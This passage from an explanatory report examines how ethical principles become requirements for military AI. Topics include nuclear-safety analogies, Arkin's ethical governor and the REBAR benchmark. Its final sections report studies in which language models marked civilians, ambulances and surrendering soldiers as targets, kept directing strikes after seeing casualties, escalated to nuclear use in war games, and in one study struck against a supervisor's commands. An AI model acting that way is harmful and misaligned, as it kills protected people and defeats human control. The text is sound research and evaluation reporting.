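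In May 1990 the Washington Post reported that the missile was still on alert despite the warnings. In June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered it off the bombers, and in December he made the order permanent. The same month, the panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University reported that it had found no technical reason for the delay, and urged the government to fit the new safety design to every weapon.

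The official sources only partly support the story of one stubborn engineer against a reckless military. Stevens gives Peurifoy great credit for persistence but also stresses luck and the leak to the press. He calls the idea that the heads of the weapons laboratories solved the problem "nonsensical", though he was Peurifoy's colleague and admits that other interpretations are possible. Weaver, a later Sandia engineer, says the laboratories were as reluctant as the military to pay for the refits, and that attention shifted only as the Cold War ended. Cheney took the missile off alert six months before the Drell panel reported, so the panel was not responsible for that change. But the panel confirms the main point, that the government kept weapons below its own 1968 standard for far too long.

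Some of the resistance was reasonable, because safety would have reduced the weapons' range and firepower. A less sensitive explosive would have made an accident much less likely to scatter plutonium, but it has only two-thirds as much energy per pound as the more sensitive kind. In 1983 the navy decided against using it in the Trident II missile, which would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, produce smaller explosions, or lose perhaps 10 per cent of its range. Official policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and for most of the Cold War those requirements took priority over safety.

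### What carries over to AI

The principle of inoperability would transfer well to the targeting system in the earlier example. The system could stop producing scores when its map was out of date or a data feed failed, just as a bomb becomes inoperable in a fire. Isolation would also help, if the software that recommends targets had no connection to any weapon. Independence would be harder to achieve, because two models trained on data from the same rural war would probably misjudge the same houses. An army therefore couldn't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both would be wrong.

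An accident should almost always leave a nuclear weapon unable to detonate, because its designers know that an unintended detonation is worse than a weapon that doesn't work. Shutting down may not be the right result for a targeting system, because designers of military AI often have to choose between two failures that can both kill people. For example, if an air defence system shuts down whenever it is uncertain, an incoming missile may kill the people the system was supposed to protect.

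Incompatibility is the hardest of these principles to apply to military AI. A designer can choose a pattern of pulses that lightning won't produce, but can't choose how civilians will appear to a sensor. The displaced families' phones looked like the fighters' phones, and fighters also have a strong incentive to look like civilians.

For safety purposes, a nuclear detonation is a release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT, so anyone with the right instruments can tell whether one has happened. There is no such definition of an unjust attack. Whether it was wrong to hit a house depends on who was inside, what the commander could have known and the attack's military value, and two honest lawyers may disagree. An army could require that its software wrongly recommend attacking no more than one home in a million, but it would first have to agree on which recommendations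 were wrong.

One advantage of software is that a developer can run three million simulated attacks without destroying anything. But the results would support claims only about the situations simulated. If nobody had thought to include families sheltering in a house once used to store rockets, the system could pass every test and still recommend attacking it.

The history of the SRAM-A is also discouraging, because the refit took more than a decade to begin even though everyone agreed that an accidental nuclear explosion would be a disaster and the engineers had a solution. Safeguards for AI will often protect foreign civilians rather than the army's own bases, so there may be less pressure to install them. The practice most worth copying may be how Sandia organises its safety assessors, who have their own budget, report directly to senior management and can challenge a design at any stage.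 Even this arrangement wasn't enough without pressure from a senator and a newspaper.

Even the safest possible nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The devices all serve the "never" half of the requirement, which covers accidents and unauthorised use. If the president gives the order, the locks open and the weapon is supposed to work, whether the war is just or the president has acted on a mistaken warning from a radar crew or an AI adviser. The engineers who made the bombs safer had no more say over such an order than the Manhattan Project scientists had in 1945. In van de Poel's terms, a modern nuclear weapon embodies safety from accidents, but its design does nothing to protect the people it is deliberately used against.

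## How are ethical principles turned into requirements for military AI?

In 1968 the designers of American nuclear weapons received a specific requirement that the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion in any accident must not exceed one in a million. Developers of military AI have mostly received principles instead, such as that AI should be "responsible" and "traceable". Somebody has to turn these principles into requirements that engineers can build to and testers can check, and many of the moral decisions arise only during that work.

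### Three sets of principles

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020. NATO agreed on six in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in June 2022. The three sets overlap a good deal.

| Subject | United States (2020) | NATO (2021) | United Kingdom (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law | No separate principle | Lawfulness | No separate principle |
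| Who answers for the system | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Understanding the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Working as intended | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Control and shutdown | Governable | Governability | Partly under responsibility |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
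| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity |

The British principle of human-centricity has no close equivalent in the other two lists. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) quotes it in full. The principle extends respect to "targets of military action" as well as to civilians and the ministry's own staff, and it gives priority to human life while "taking account of military necessity". However, none of the three lists specifies how much danger to civilians is too much.

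NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, and Britain's principles are the basis of JSP 936, a defence ministry policy that took effect later that year. The Pentagon based a 2022 implementation plan on the American principles, but it is unclear how much they still guide its decisions in 2026. A separate American policy requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as current. But that policy covers only weapons, so it can't replace principles that cover AI in general.

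In *Responsible by Design* (2025), GC REAIM, an international commission of experts connected with the REAIM summits, also advises governments to let legal and ethical considerations shape military AI from the start of its design. The commission can't bind any government, and its guidance covers the whole military domain, so someone still has to work out what it means for a particular system.

### What "traceable" leaves open

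Some evidence suggests that reading ethical principles changes little by itself. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) cites a survey that put ethical dilemmas to software engineering students and professional developers. Those who had seen a code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who hadn't, though survey answers may not match what people do at work.

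Turning a principle into requirements is hard partly because a single principle can mean several things. Under the American principle of traceability, roughly, the people involved should understand the technology well enough, and its methods, data and design records should be open to audit. To make the targeting system traceable, an engineer at its developer could record where the training data came from and who approved each version. She could have the software log the images and phone signals used for each score. Or she could replace the model with a simpler one that an analyst can follow, though this might make the system less accurate.

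Blanchard and colleagues distinguish the transparency of a system from the transparency of its development, and treat traceability as the latter. On that reading, the developer could fully satisfy the traceability principle and still be unable to explain why the house with four families in it got a high score.

The principle also doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, who needs it, or how long the army must keep the logs. Detailed logs would help an investigator, but an enemy who captured them could learn how the army finds its targets. The Pentagon treats audits as part of traceability, while the British Ministry of Defence treats them as part of understanding, so a company that sells to both may have to present the same audit under two headings.

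### The Oxford method

Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, who worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, think that defence organisations have moved from principles to tools too quickly. The Pentagon's innovation unit, for example, gives project managers questions such as whether they have clearly defined tasks, but no criteria for a good answer. They call the result *ethics devolution*, in which an institution leaves difficult moral decisions to employees who may lack the expertise or resources to make them.

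The group would give those decisions to an independent ethics board. Its members would include experts in AI, law and military ethics, and people from the defence organisation and its suppliers. Civil society groups and bodies such as the ICRC would represent civilians. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the members would look for rules whose effects everyone could accept as fair. They would work in three steps.

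*Choosing a model of the life cycle.* The board divides the system's life into stages and records who is accountable at each stage and what could go wrong. Taddeo and colleagues suggest procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. A stage missing from the model gets no requirements. If the model for the targeting system ended when the army accepted the software, nobody would have to check the age of the map in use. Too many stages would make the guidance unwieldy and soon out of date.

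*Deriving requirements for each stage.* The board identifies a principle's purpose and then works out what would serve it, much as some judges interpret a constitution. The group rejects a literal reading because it can defeat the purpose of the text, and a search for original intent because no elected legislature wrote these principles. For human-centricity at the procurement stage, the group's sample requirements include an analysis of the ethical risks with a plan to reduce them, a cost–benefit analysis, and evidence that the supplier shares information when asked. A project that doesn't meet the requirements can't move on to design.

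*Setting criteria for balancing.* Principles can conflict, as when the more robust of two systems is also the less transparent. The board decides in advance which principle takes priority in which conditions, and how strictly a project must meet each requirement. An army might tolerate patchy records from the supplier of software that orders uniforms, but it should be much stricter with the supplier of targeting software, because the same gap in responsibility could lead to deaths.

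The method's main strength is that it requires a particular body to make decisions that would otherwise fall to whoever writes the code. But it does not extend to engineering. The sample requirements are hypothetical, and one calls for an analysis showing that possible breaches of rights are proportionate, which gives an engineer little more guidance than before. Taddeo and colleagues also leave open how an organisation would implement and verify the requirements.

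The board may be hard to assemble. Families in an enemy city are unlikely to get a seat, and a charity can speak for them but can't consent for them. A general, a software company and a human rights group may not agree. Independent members are also hard to find. The British defence ministry funded this research, and Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board. The group discloses both facts, but they suggest that few people know this field well without having ties to it.

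### Five choices with a price

Whoever writes the guidance has to make choices that the principles don't settle. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the literature on AI governance and found five such choices, each with a trade-off.

In defence, the model of an AI system's life cycle also affects allies. If two armies divide the life cycle differently, each will find it harder to check the other's work before borrowing its software.

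An organisation also has to decide whom to involve in setting the requirements. It can consult people and then decide for itself, or it can let them share in the decision. Wider participation may be fairer, but it is slower, and people can't discuss a system properly if most of the facts about it are secret.

The organisation also has to decide what accountability is for. Checks before release work better for making developers comply with the principles, while reports published after use work better for explaining to the public what happened. An army could do both, but it would cost more.

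Audits raise a similar problem. Defence guidance tends to favour numerical measures, which help predict how a system will behave. But they can hide conflicts between principles, and people may start trying to improve the score instead of what it is meant to measure. Auditors who looked only at the targeting system's accuracy might never ask why analysts have to clear forty recommendations by noon. Internal auditors usually have better access, while external ones are less likely to be lenient with the organisation. The Pentagon's innovation unit calls it a red flag if a supplier refuses outside audits without a very compelling reason.

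The last choice is how much to disclose. An army has good reasons to hide some details of a targeting system, but it could still publish the criteria it uses to decide what stays secret.

### Australia's method and JSP 936

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, by Kate Devitt and colleagues, in 2020. It grew out of a workshop and groups ethical questions under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It also provides three tools. Developers use a checklist to describe the military context, the decisions the AI will support, how people will work with it and how they will verify it. They use a risk matrix to record each ethical issue with an action, a timeline, a responsible person and the current status. For riskier projects, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which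 the defence organisation can use when reviewing whether a new weapon is lawful.

The matrix is the most useful of these for the targeting system. The risk that the population map goes out of date would have its own row, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible. In the example, nobody was responsible for it. Blanchard and colleagues object that the method doesn't show how to derive requirements from the five headings, or what wider process would ensure that teams apply it honestly. Without these, a team could fill in every row with a vague promise.

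The Australian Defence Force has since published policy for its use of AI, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. But an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, argues that published doctrine still doesn't set the standard for a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike when the whole process takes less than 90 seconds.

The British ministry has done more to specify who must decide. JSP 936, its November 2024 Joint Service Publication on "dependable" AI, directs defence organisations on how to apply the 2022 principles. Each major organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this. Project teams assess the ethical risks of what they are building, and the most serious go to senior officials or ministers.

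This deals with part of the problem of ethics devolution, because a junior developer no longer has to settle a hard question alone. But the senior officers belong to organisations that want the systems to go ahead, and a general policy can't set details such as how old a map may be. The policy also hasn't ended the argument about safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe a new government that has strengthened its commitment to military AI.

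### From "traceable" to a test

The Australian method and JSP 936 leave the last steps to each project. For the targeting system, those steps could start with the purpose of traceability. The commander needs to know what a recommendation is based on before she acts, and investigators need to be able to reconstruct it afterwards. The norm might therefore be that nobody may act on a recommendation without seeing where its information came from and how old it is, and that the army must be able to reproduce every recommendation later. Four requirements could follow from this norm.

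| Requirement | Test | Responsible person | Withdraw the system if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software gives a home no score when the population map is over 24 hours old | Testers enter 300 homes with older maps, and none may get a score | Lead integrator | A home gets a score from an older map in live use |
| The software stores the inputs, model version and threshold behind every score | An outside auditor reruns 300 stored cases, and every score must match | Developer's chief engineer | Any score lacks a complete record |
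| The software gives no scores in kinds of terrain where nobody has tested the model | Testers enter 300 locations in untested terrain, and none may get a score | Army's head of testing | A score appears for untested terrain |
| Analysts notice missing or contradictory evidence at their normal workload | Trainers plant 100 faults over several weeks, and analysts must catch at least 95 | Head of the intelligence team | Analysts catch fewer than 90 in a later round |

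As with nuclear weapons, if a system passes 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only in conditions like those of the tests. Either the rule about old maps or the rule about untested terrain would have kept the families' house off the list, because the integrators updated the map once a month and the model came from a rural war.

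The 24-hour limit needs a reason. Suppose displaced families move into 2 per cent of the city's empty buildings each day. After 30 days, about 45 per cent of the buildings that a map shows as empty will be occupied (1 − 0.98³⁰), compared with 2 per cent after one day. Even with a day-old map, if all forty buildings on each morning's list are marked as empty, an average of 0.8 of them will be occupied.

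The army might therefore also require a drone crew to look at each building in the hour before the attack. If homes become occupied at the same rate as before, the expected number of newly occupied homes falls to about 0.03 a morning, or roughly one a month, provided the crew sees everyone there. This rule comes more from the legal duty to take precautions than from traceability, and an army probably can't make a system safe by applying any one principle.

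Someone still has to decide whether one family a month is acceptable, and how many strikes the army should give up because it is short of drones. In the Oxford method the ethics board decides, and under JSP 936 it would probably be a senior official or a minister. Whoever decides should also settle who may waive the rule, because a commander whose troops are under fire will eventually ask for a waiver.

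The conditions for withdrawal are the easiest part to write but perhaps the hardest to apply, because once the army suspends the software, its analysts have to find targets by other means, possibly with worse information. If the army no longer trains them to do this, it will be very reluctant to suspend the software. It could prepare by having its staff work without the software for a day each month, and by giving someone who isn't running the operation the power to suspend it.

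Traceability has limits even when all of this works, because a system can be fully traceable, with excellent records, and still recommend an unjust attack.

### Evidence from real projects

Most of the evidence on these methods shows that people followed a process, and very little shows that harm decreased. In 2021, Australian defence researchers applied the 2020 method to a tactical command-and-control system, which is software that helps officers direct units in the field. Because the system was still only a concept, the researchers could look for ethical risks but couldn't count mistakes in use.

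Athena AI is an Australian decision-support tool, built around an AI classifier, that is meant to help forces comply with international humanitarian law. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study of the project, describes how the team began with scenarios from a former military legal officer. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios, and these discussions led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months in light of the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts. The team also used the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet, to identify risks, which it recorded in a matrix. At each milestone the team checks whether it has dealt with each risk, removed it through a design choice, or still needs to watch it.

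This is a serious effort, although a long framework isn't necessarily a good one. A review like the six-monthly one might have caught the problem with the rural training data in the targeting example. But none of these steps measures whether officers make fewer mistakes with Athena than without it.

ATRACT, a British research project, is developing drones that would help medics find wounded soldiers and decide whom to treat first. Its researchers have studied the ethical questions alongside the engineering. A bad treatment decision can kill, but rescue raises easier ethical questions than attack because the wounded and the medics want the same thing. Because the work is still research, there is no evidence yet from ATRACT of how such a design would affect deaths in a war.

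*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) examines eight documented failures between 1988 and 2025 and considers how particular safeguards might have changed them. It proposes named people who are accountable, adversarial audits with tests the developer hasn't seen, tiered deployment thresholds, and a common NATO evaluation standard. The tests are kept secret because a developer who knows them can tune the model to pass. Chateigner found that each safeguard addressed a documented kind of failure, but none was enough alone.

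That conclusion is plausible and fits the targeting example, in which the map, the training data and the workload all contributed. But the cases are weak evidence that the safeguards would work. Chateigner knew how each case had ended, and a check that looks decisive in hindsight may fail when people are tired or in a hurry. We also can't tell from failures alone how often armies had disasters despite similar safeguards, or avoided disasters without them.

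An army could get better evidence without waiting for a war by giving the same simulated city to two groups of staff, one with the safeguards and one without, and counting how many occupied homes each group attacks and how many real targets it misses. Trainers could repeat the exercise after every major update. Persuading armies to run these tests may be harder, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI ethics in defence faces a paradox* (2026), a talk on a review of more than 1,000 publications, attributes faltering implementation largely to interactions between obstacles.

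## Can a machine be made to follow the ethics of war itself?

A rule that stops software from scoring a house when the map is out of date can work without encoding anything about war. Some engineers have tried the more ambitious task of programming the law of war into the weapon, so that it checks whether each attack is lawful before carrying it out.

Engineers restrict a machine by blocking actions that somebody has described in advance, whereas a machine with moral judgement would work out what it ought to do, even in situations nobody had described. A speed limiter needs no understanding of danger to restrict a lorry, and neither does the strong link that blocks stray electricity in a nuclear bomb. Restricting a weapon under the law of war is harder because the law uses words such as "civilian" and "excessive". An engineer can write a rule that blocks excessive attacks, but somebody or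 something still has to judge which attacks are excessive.

### The ethical governor

The classic design is the *ethical governor*, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. They borrowed the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It works roughly like this:

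1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks whether the robot is certain enough that the target is an enemy. People set the required level of certainty before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the orders for that mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
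4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there isn't one, it blocks the attack even though no rule forbids it.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition and picks the least harmful of the rest. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

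When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason so that the robot's planning software or its operator can try something else.

The last step needs a standard for "too great". Arkin's team used a table that set the most civilian harm the governor would allow for each level of military importance.

| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
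| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The researchers stressed that these values were hypothetical, but a working version would need a similar table, and somebody would have to choose its values. In the researchers' table, a target of the highest importance justifies even the worst category of civilian harm. The governor applies that judgement, which a person has already made, without assessing whether it is right.

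The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose other software always proposed attacking any enemy it had identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the table permitted a low level of harm for a target of that importance.

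These scenarios show that the logic works when the drone has identified everything correctly, which Arkin's team acknowledged was a major assumption. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin defended using fairly simple logic, saying the material is "so explicit in many cases". That is true of a hospital marked on a map but less true of a family that moved into an empty house last week.

In the targeting example, a governor would probably have allowed the attack on the house even with every rule working as written. The model's confidence score for fighters being inside was high, the old map showed no reason to prohibit the attack, and the estimate of civilian harm was low. Arkin's larger hope, that robots might one day fight more humanely than soldiers, therefore depends heavily on what the robots can recognise.

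It is unclear whether the US military ever meant to use the design. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after submitting such a project.

### Picking out the combatants

The duty of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Suppose 10,000 people live in a district and 100 of them are combatants. A classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of the combatants and 95 per cent of the civilians.

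| | Flagged as combatants | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilians | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 people the classifier flags, 95 (about 16 per cent) are combatants and 495 are civilians. Most are civilians because, although the classifier wrongly flags only one civilian in twenty, civilians far outnumber combatants.

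This could defeat the governor's check on certainty. If the engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, it might assign each person it flagged a 95 per cent probability of being a combatant, when the true probability in this district was 16 per cent. All 590 would pass the check of a governor that required 90 per cent certainty. Engineers can correct for this if they know what share of the population is fighting, but armies rarely know that, and the share can change from one street to the next.

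A much better classifier would solve the problem. If it found 95 of the 100 combatants and wrongly flagged no more than 5 of the 9,900 civilians, or about one in 2,000, at least 95 per cent of the people it flagged would be combatants.

Checking each flagged person with a second sensor also helps. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 90 combatants and 25 civilians will remain flagged. A third such sensor would leave about 86 combatants and one civilian. But sensors can share a weakness, as the backups in the nuclear forces did. A man carrying a long tool at dusk, for example, may look armed to every camera that sees him.

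A human sentry who was right 95 per cent of the time would also suspect mostly civilians, so the example doesn't show that people are better at this than machines. To judge whether a weapon that is 95 per cent accurate can respect distinction, we also need to know who is in the area. Among 10,000 people at a front line, 9,000 of them combatants, the same classifier would flag 8,550 combatants and 50 civilians, so more than 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. The 50 civilians would still be entitled to precautions.

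Labelling people correctly is also difficult, because whether someone is a lawful target depends partly on what they are doing, which may not be visible. A farmer who picks up a rifle to protect his sheep is still a civilian, and a soldier who is wounded or has surrendered is no longer a lawful target. Under a rule in Arkin's design, the robot would call friendly forces to take such soldiers prisoner, but the rule is useful only if the sensors can recognise a surrender.

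### Weighing advantage against harm

Even with a perfect classifier, a machine would have to compare an attack's civilian harm with its military advantage to judge whether the attack was proportionate. These have no common unit. Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and ruined homes, while the advantage might be a destroyed radar, a day's delay to an enemy column or a safer road for supplies. A program can't weigh one against the other until somebody decides how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies.

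Suppose an army's staff rate the advantage of destroying a radar at 8 points, expect the attack to kill three civilians, and allow the attack only if the harm scores no more than the advantage. The attack passes if each death counts as 2 points, for a total of 6, but fails if each counts as 3, for a total of 9. A better sensor might show that two people would die rather than three, but it can't show how many points a death is worth. The law doesn't set the pass mark either. It prohibits "excessive" harm, which isn't obviously the same as harm that scores one point more than the advantage.

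Military advantage and civilian harm both change with context. The radar may be very valuable the night before an air raid and nearly worthless the morning after. Cutting the power to a district may do little harm until the hospital's generators run out of fuel, and then a great deal. The advantage can also depend on plans the machine hasn't been given, such as a feint or a ceasefire due at noon. In Arkin's design, people rate the importance of the targets before the mission, so the governor could keep applying an outdated rating.

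*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous weapon could calculate weights for proportionality and force protection, which stands in for military advantage, by simulating many situations in which their levels differ. It would then use those weights to decide whether to fire. But the test case assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both, and getting those scores is much of the problem. Simulations also cannot show how much a civilian's life ought to count, and the weights would depend on which situations the designers chose to simulate.

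Commanders don't have a common unit either, and two reasonable commanders may disagree about the same attack. An army could argue that a table which officers and lawyers had filled in calmly before the fighting would be more consistent than a tired commander's instinct. Others could also inspect the table and object to it. This is a good argument for using the table only to block attacks, never to justify them. A commander can then still call off an attack that the table allows if she sees something the officers and lawyers didn't anticipate. If she treats the table as permission, they have in effect made the decision for her without seeing the place she is attacking.

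### Where rules may be enough

Simple rules work better when they limit a weapon to situations that don't require difficult judgements. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles doesn't have to distinguish combatants from civilians, because missiles carry no people. Using a weapon against radar stations in an empty desert rarely requires weighing civilian harm, because civilians are unlikely to be nearby.

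Designers can also make the rule stricter than the law, for example by having the weapon hold fire unless it has good evidence that there are no civilians in the blast area. Questions of proportionality would then rarely arise. The army would have to forgo some attacks that the law permits, which may be a reasonable condition for using an autonomous weapon at all. An enemy could exploit the rule by keeping civilians close to its radars, so the army would need another way to deal with those targets.

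An army that relies on narrow rules also has to restrict where and when an automatic weapon operates, and check that the setting stays simple. Civilians can be present even at sea, where the Vincennes shot down an airliner flying in a civilian corridor, and a desert can fill with refugees in a week.

### Trying to measure ethics

DARPA, the US defence department's advanced research agency, is trying to find out how well autonomous weapons could follow human ethical norms. Its ASIMOV programme, named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, is meant to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it. It doesn't build weapons or write their software. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if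 what we're trying to do is even possible."

ASIMOV was planned as a two-phase, 24-month programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The contracts date from late 2024, so the work should be ending in late 2026. As of early December 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have announced that it has finished, extended or cancelled the programme.

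ASIMOV has probably produced one benchmark. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded method for scoring the ethical performance of autonomous systems. The paper doesn't mention ASIMOV, but several of the researchers work for the software company Kitware, which announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract to develop such a benchmark (Kitware, 2024). Others work for Duality, which supplied the simulator and was also working on ASIMOV, according to a press release in Military Embedded Systems (2025).

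REBAR breaks the Pentagon's five AI principles down into 135 things that a simulator can measure. Each has a difficulty rating from 0 to 100. For example, the difficulty of spotting a vehicle depends on the rain, the fog, the position of the sun and the drone's altitude. The easiest of these conditions sets the rating, so spotting a vehicle through thick fog on a day without rain is rated only 10.

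Under this scoring method, a drone can get a higher score by failing an easy test. Suppose it takes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, its score is 30, the lowest difficulty it passed, with a "confidence" of 100 per cent. If it fails only the easiest, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the score would therefore prefer a drone that had failed a test. Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate.

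The team tested REBAR on a simulated drone that searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. The 215 set-ups varied the number of civilians and their distances. The drone was good at classifying civilians and enemies, and it usually completed its mission. But it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

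The drone could recognise civilians but did not act on what it recognised, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown. It ran a fairly simple search program, so the result is little evidence of what a more careful design could do.

The term "ethical difficulty" is also somewhat misleading. In one example, finding an object in an open field on a clear day has the lowest difficulty, and finding it in a cluttered place in the rain has the highest. This mostly measures how hard the object is to see. Even in perfect weather, when Arkin's convoy would be easy to see, it would still be hard to decide whether to risk killing the people in the taxi.

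### Language models and the law of war

An engineer can read the ethical governor's list of prohibitions, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, normally has no such list controlling what it does. Its restraint is a tendency learned in training. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of text, then reward the answers that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests.

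A language model might recognise that washing on a roof suggests a family lives there, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. But an engineer can't read through the model's prohibitions to see what is missing, and can only test how it behaves. Written instructions don't remove this problem. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) points out that even if a system has explicit code for when to ask a human, a language model may have to interpret what the code requires.

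Models usually refuse requests that are plainly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent.

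Models do worse when they have to choose targets themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models through 14-turn simulated conflicts and counted how often the models chose to strike a purely civilian target.

| Model | Average civilian strikes per simulation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
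| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 |

The intervals are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, although Gemini 2.5 did significantly better than Llama 3.1. GPT-4o refused nearly every openly illegal request in one experiment, but in the other it selected between one and two civilian targets per simulation. The experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of how a model will behave when running a campaign. An officer is also unlikely to ask openly for a war crime.

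Researchers have also tested newer models. *WARBENCH* (2026) stress-tests leading commercial models in military scenarios to see where they overlook international law. The most recent test, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), was published in November and included GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, villagers, journalists and medics, and asked the models to mark targets in drone images. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

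In another task, models reported whether people were visible below a drone. Each positive report was followed by a strike and an image of the results. Most models continued the task after seeing casualties. The researchers also used real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. Many models marked the school as a target. According to Vals AI, an American strike had hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children.

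The Vals AI test shows that newer models can still fail at the basic task of leaving protected people off a list of targets. It also shows a weakness in relying on refusals, since models typically refuse to make the final decision to strike but may still supply the information that leads to one. The test can't be used to estimate how often a finished military system would attack civilians. Vals AI did not set out to measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, most of the drone images were artificial, and the models weren't making the final decision to strike.

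### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London studied how language models behave when the stakes are extremely high. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

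At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen actions close to it, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule escalated them to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

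GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline, but every time in games with one. Payne suspects that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. Some restraint seems to have survived, since it still tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne couldn't confirm this explanation without access to the details of OpenAI's training. Whatever the cause, an army that tests a model only in calm conditions may learn little about how it will behave under a deadline.

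The 95 per cent figure should be interpreted with caution because the rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also based the two countries loosely on the Cold War rivals and described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. A model that escalated may have been playing the game well, or playing the role it was given. But the rules can't explain all of the models' behaviour, because GPT-5.2 usually held back in the games without a deadline, and lost every one it played against another model.

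Twenty-one games are also too few for precise estimates. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. No human players took part, so we don't know how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. The concern is that language models will increasingly advise the people who make nuclear decisions. Payne doesn't suggest that anyone plans to let the models make those decisions themselves.

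Other simulations had similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. Some simulations ended in a nuclear strike that violated a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

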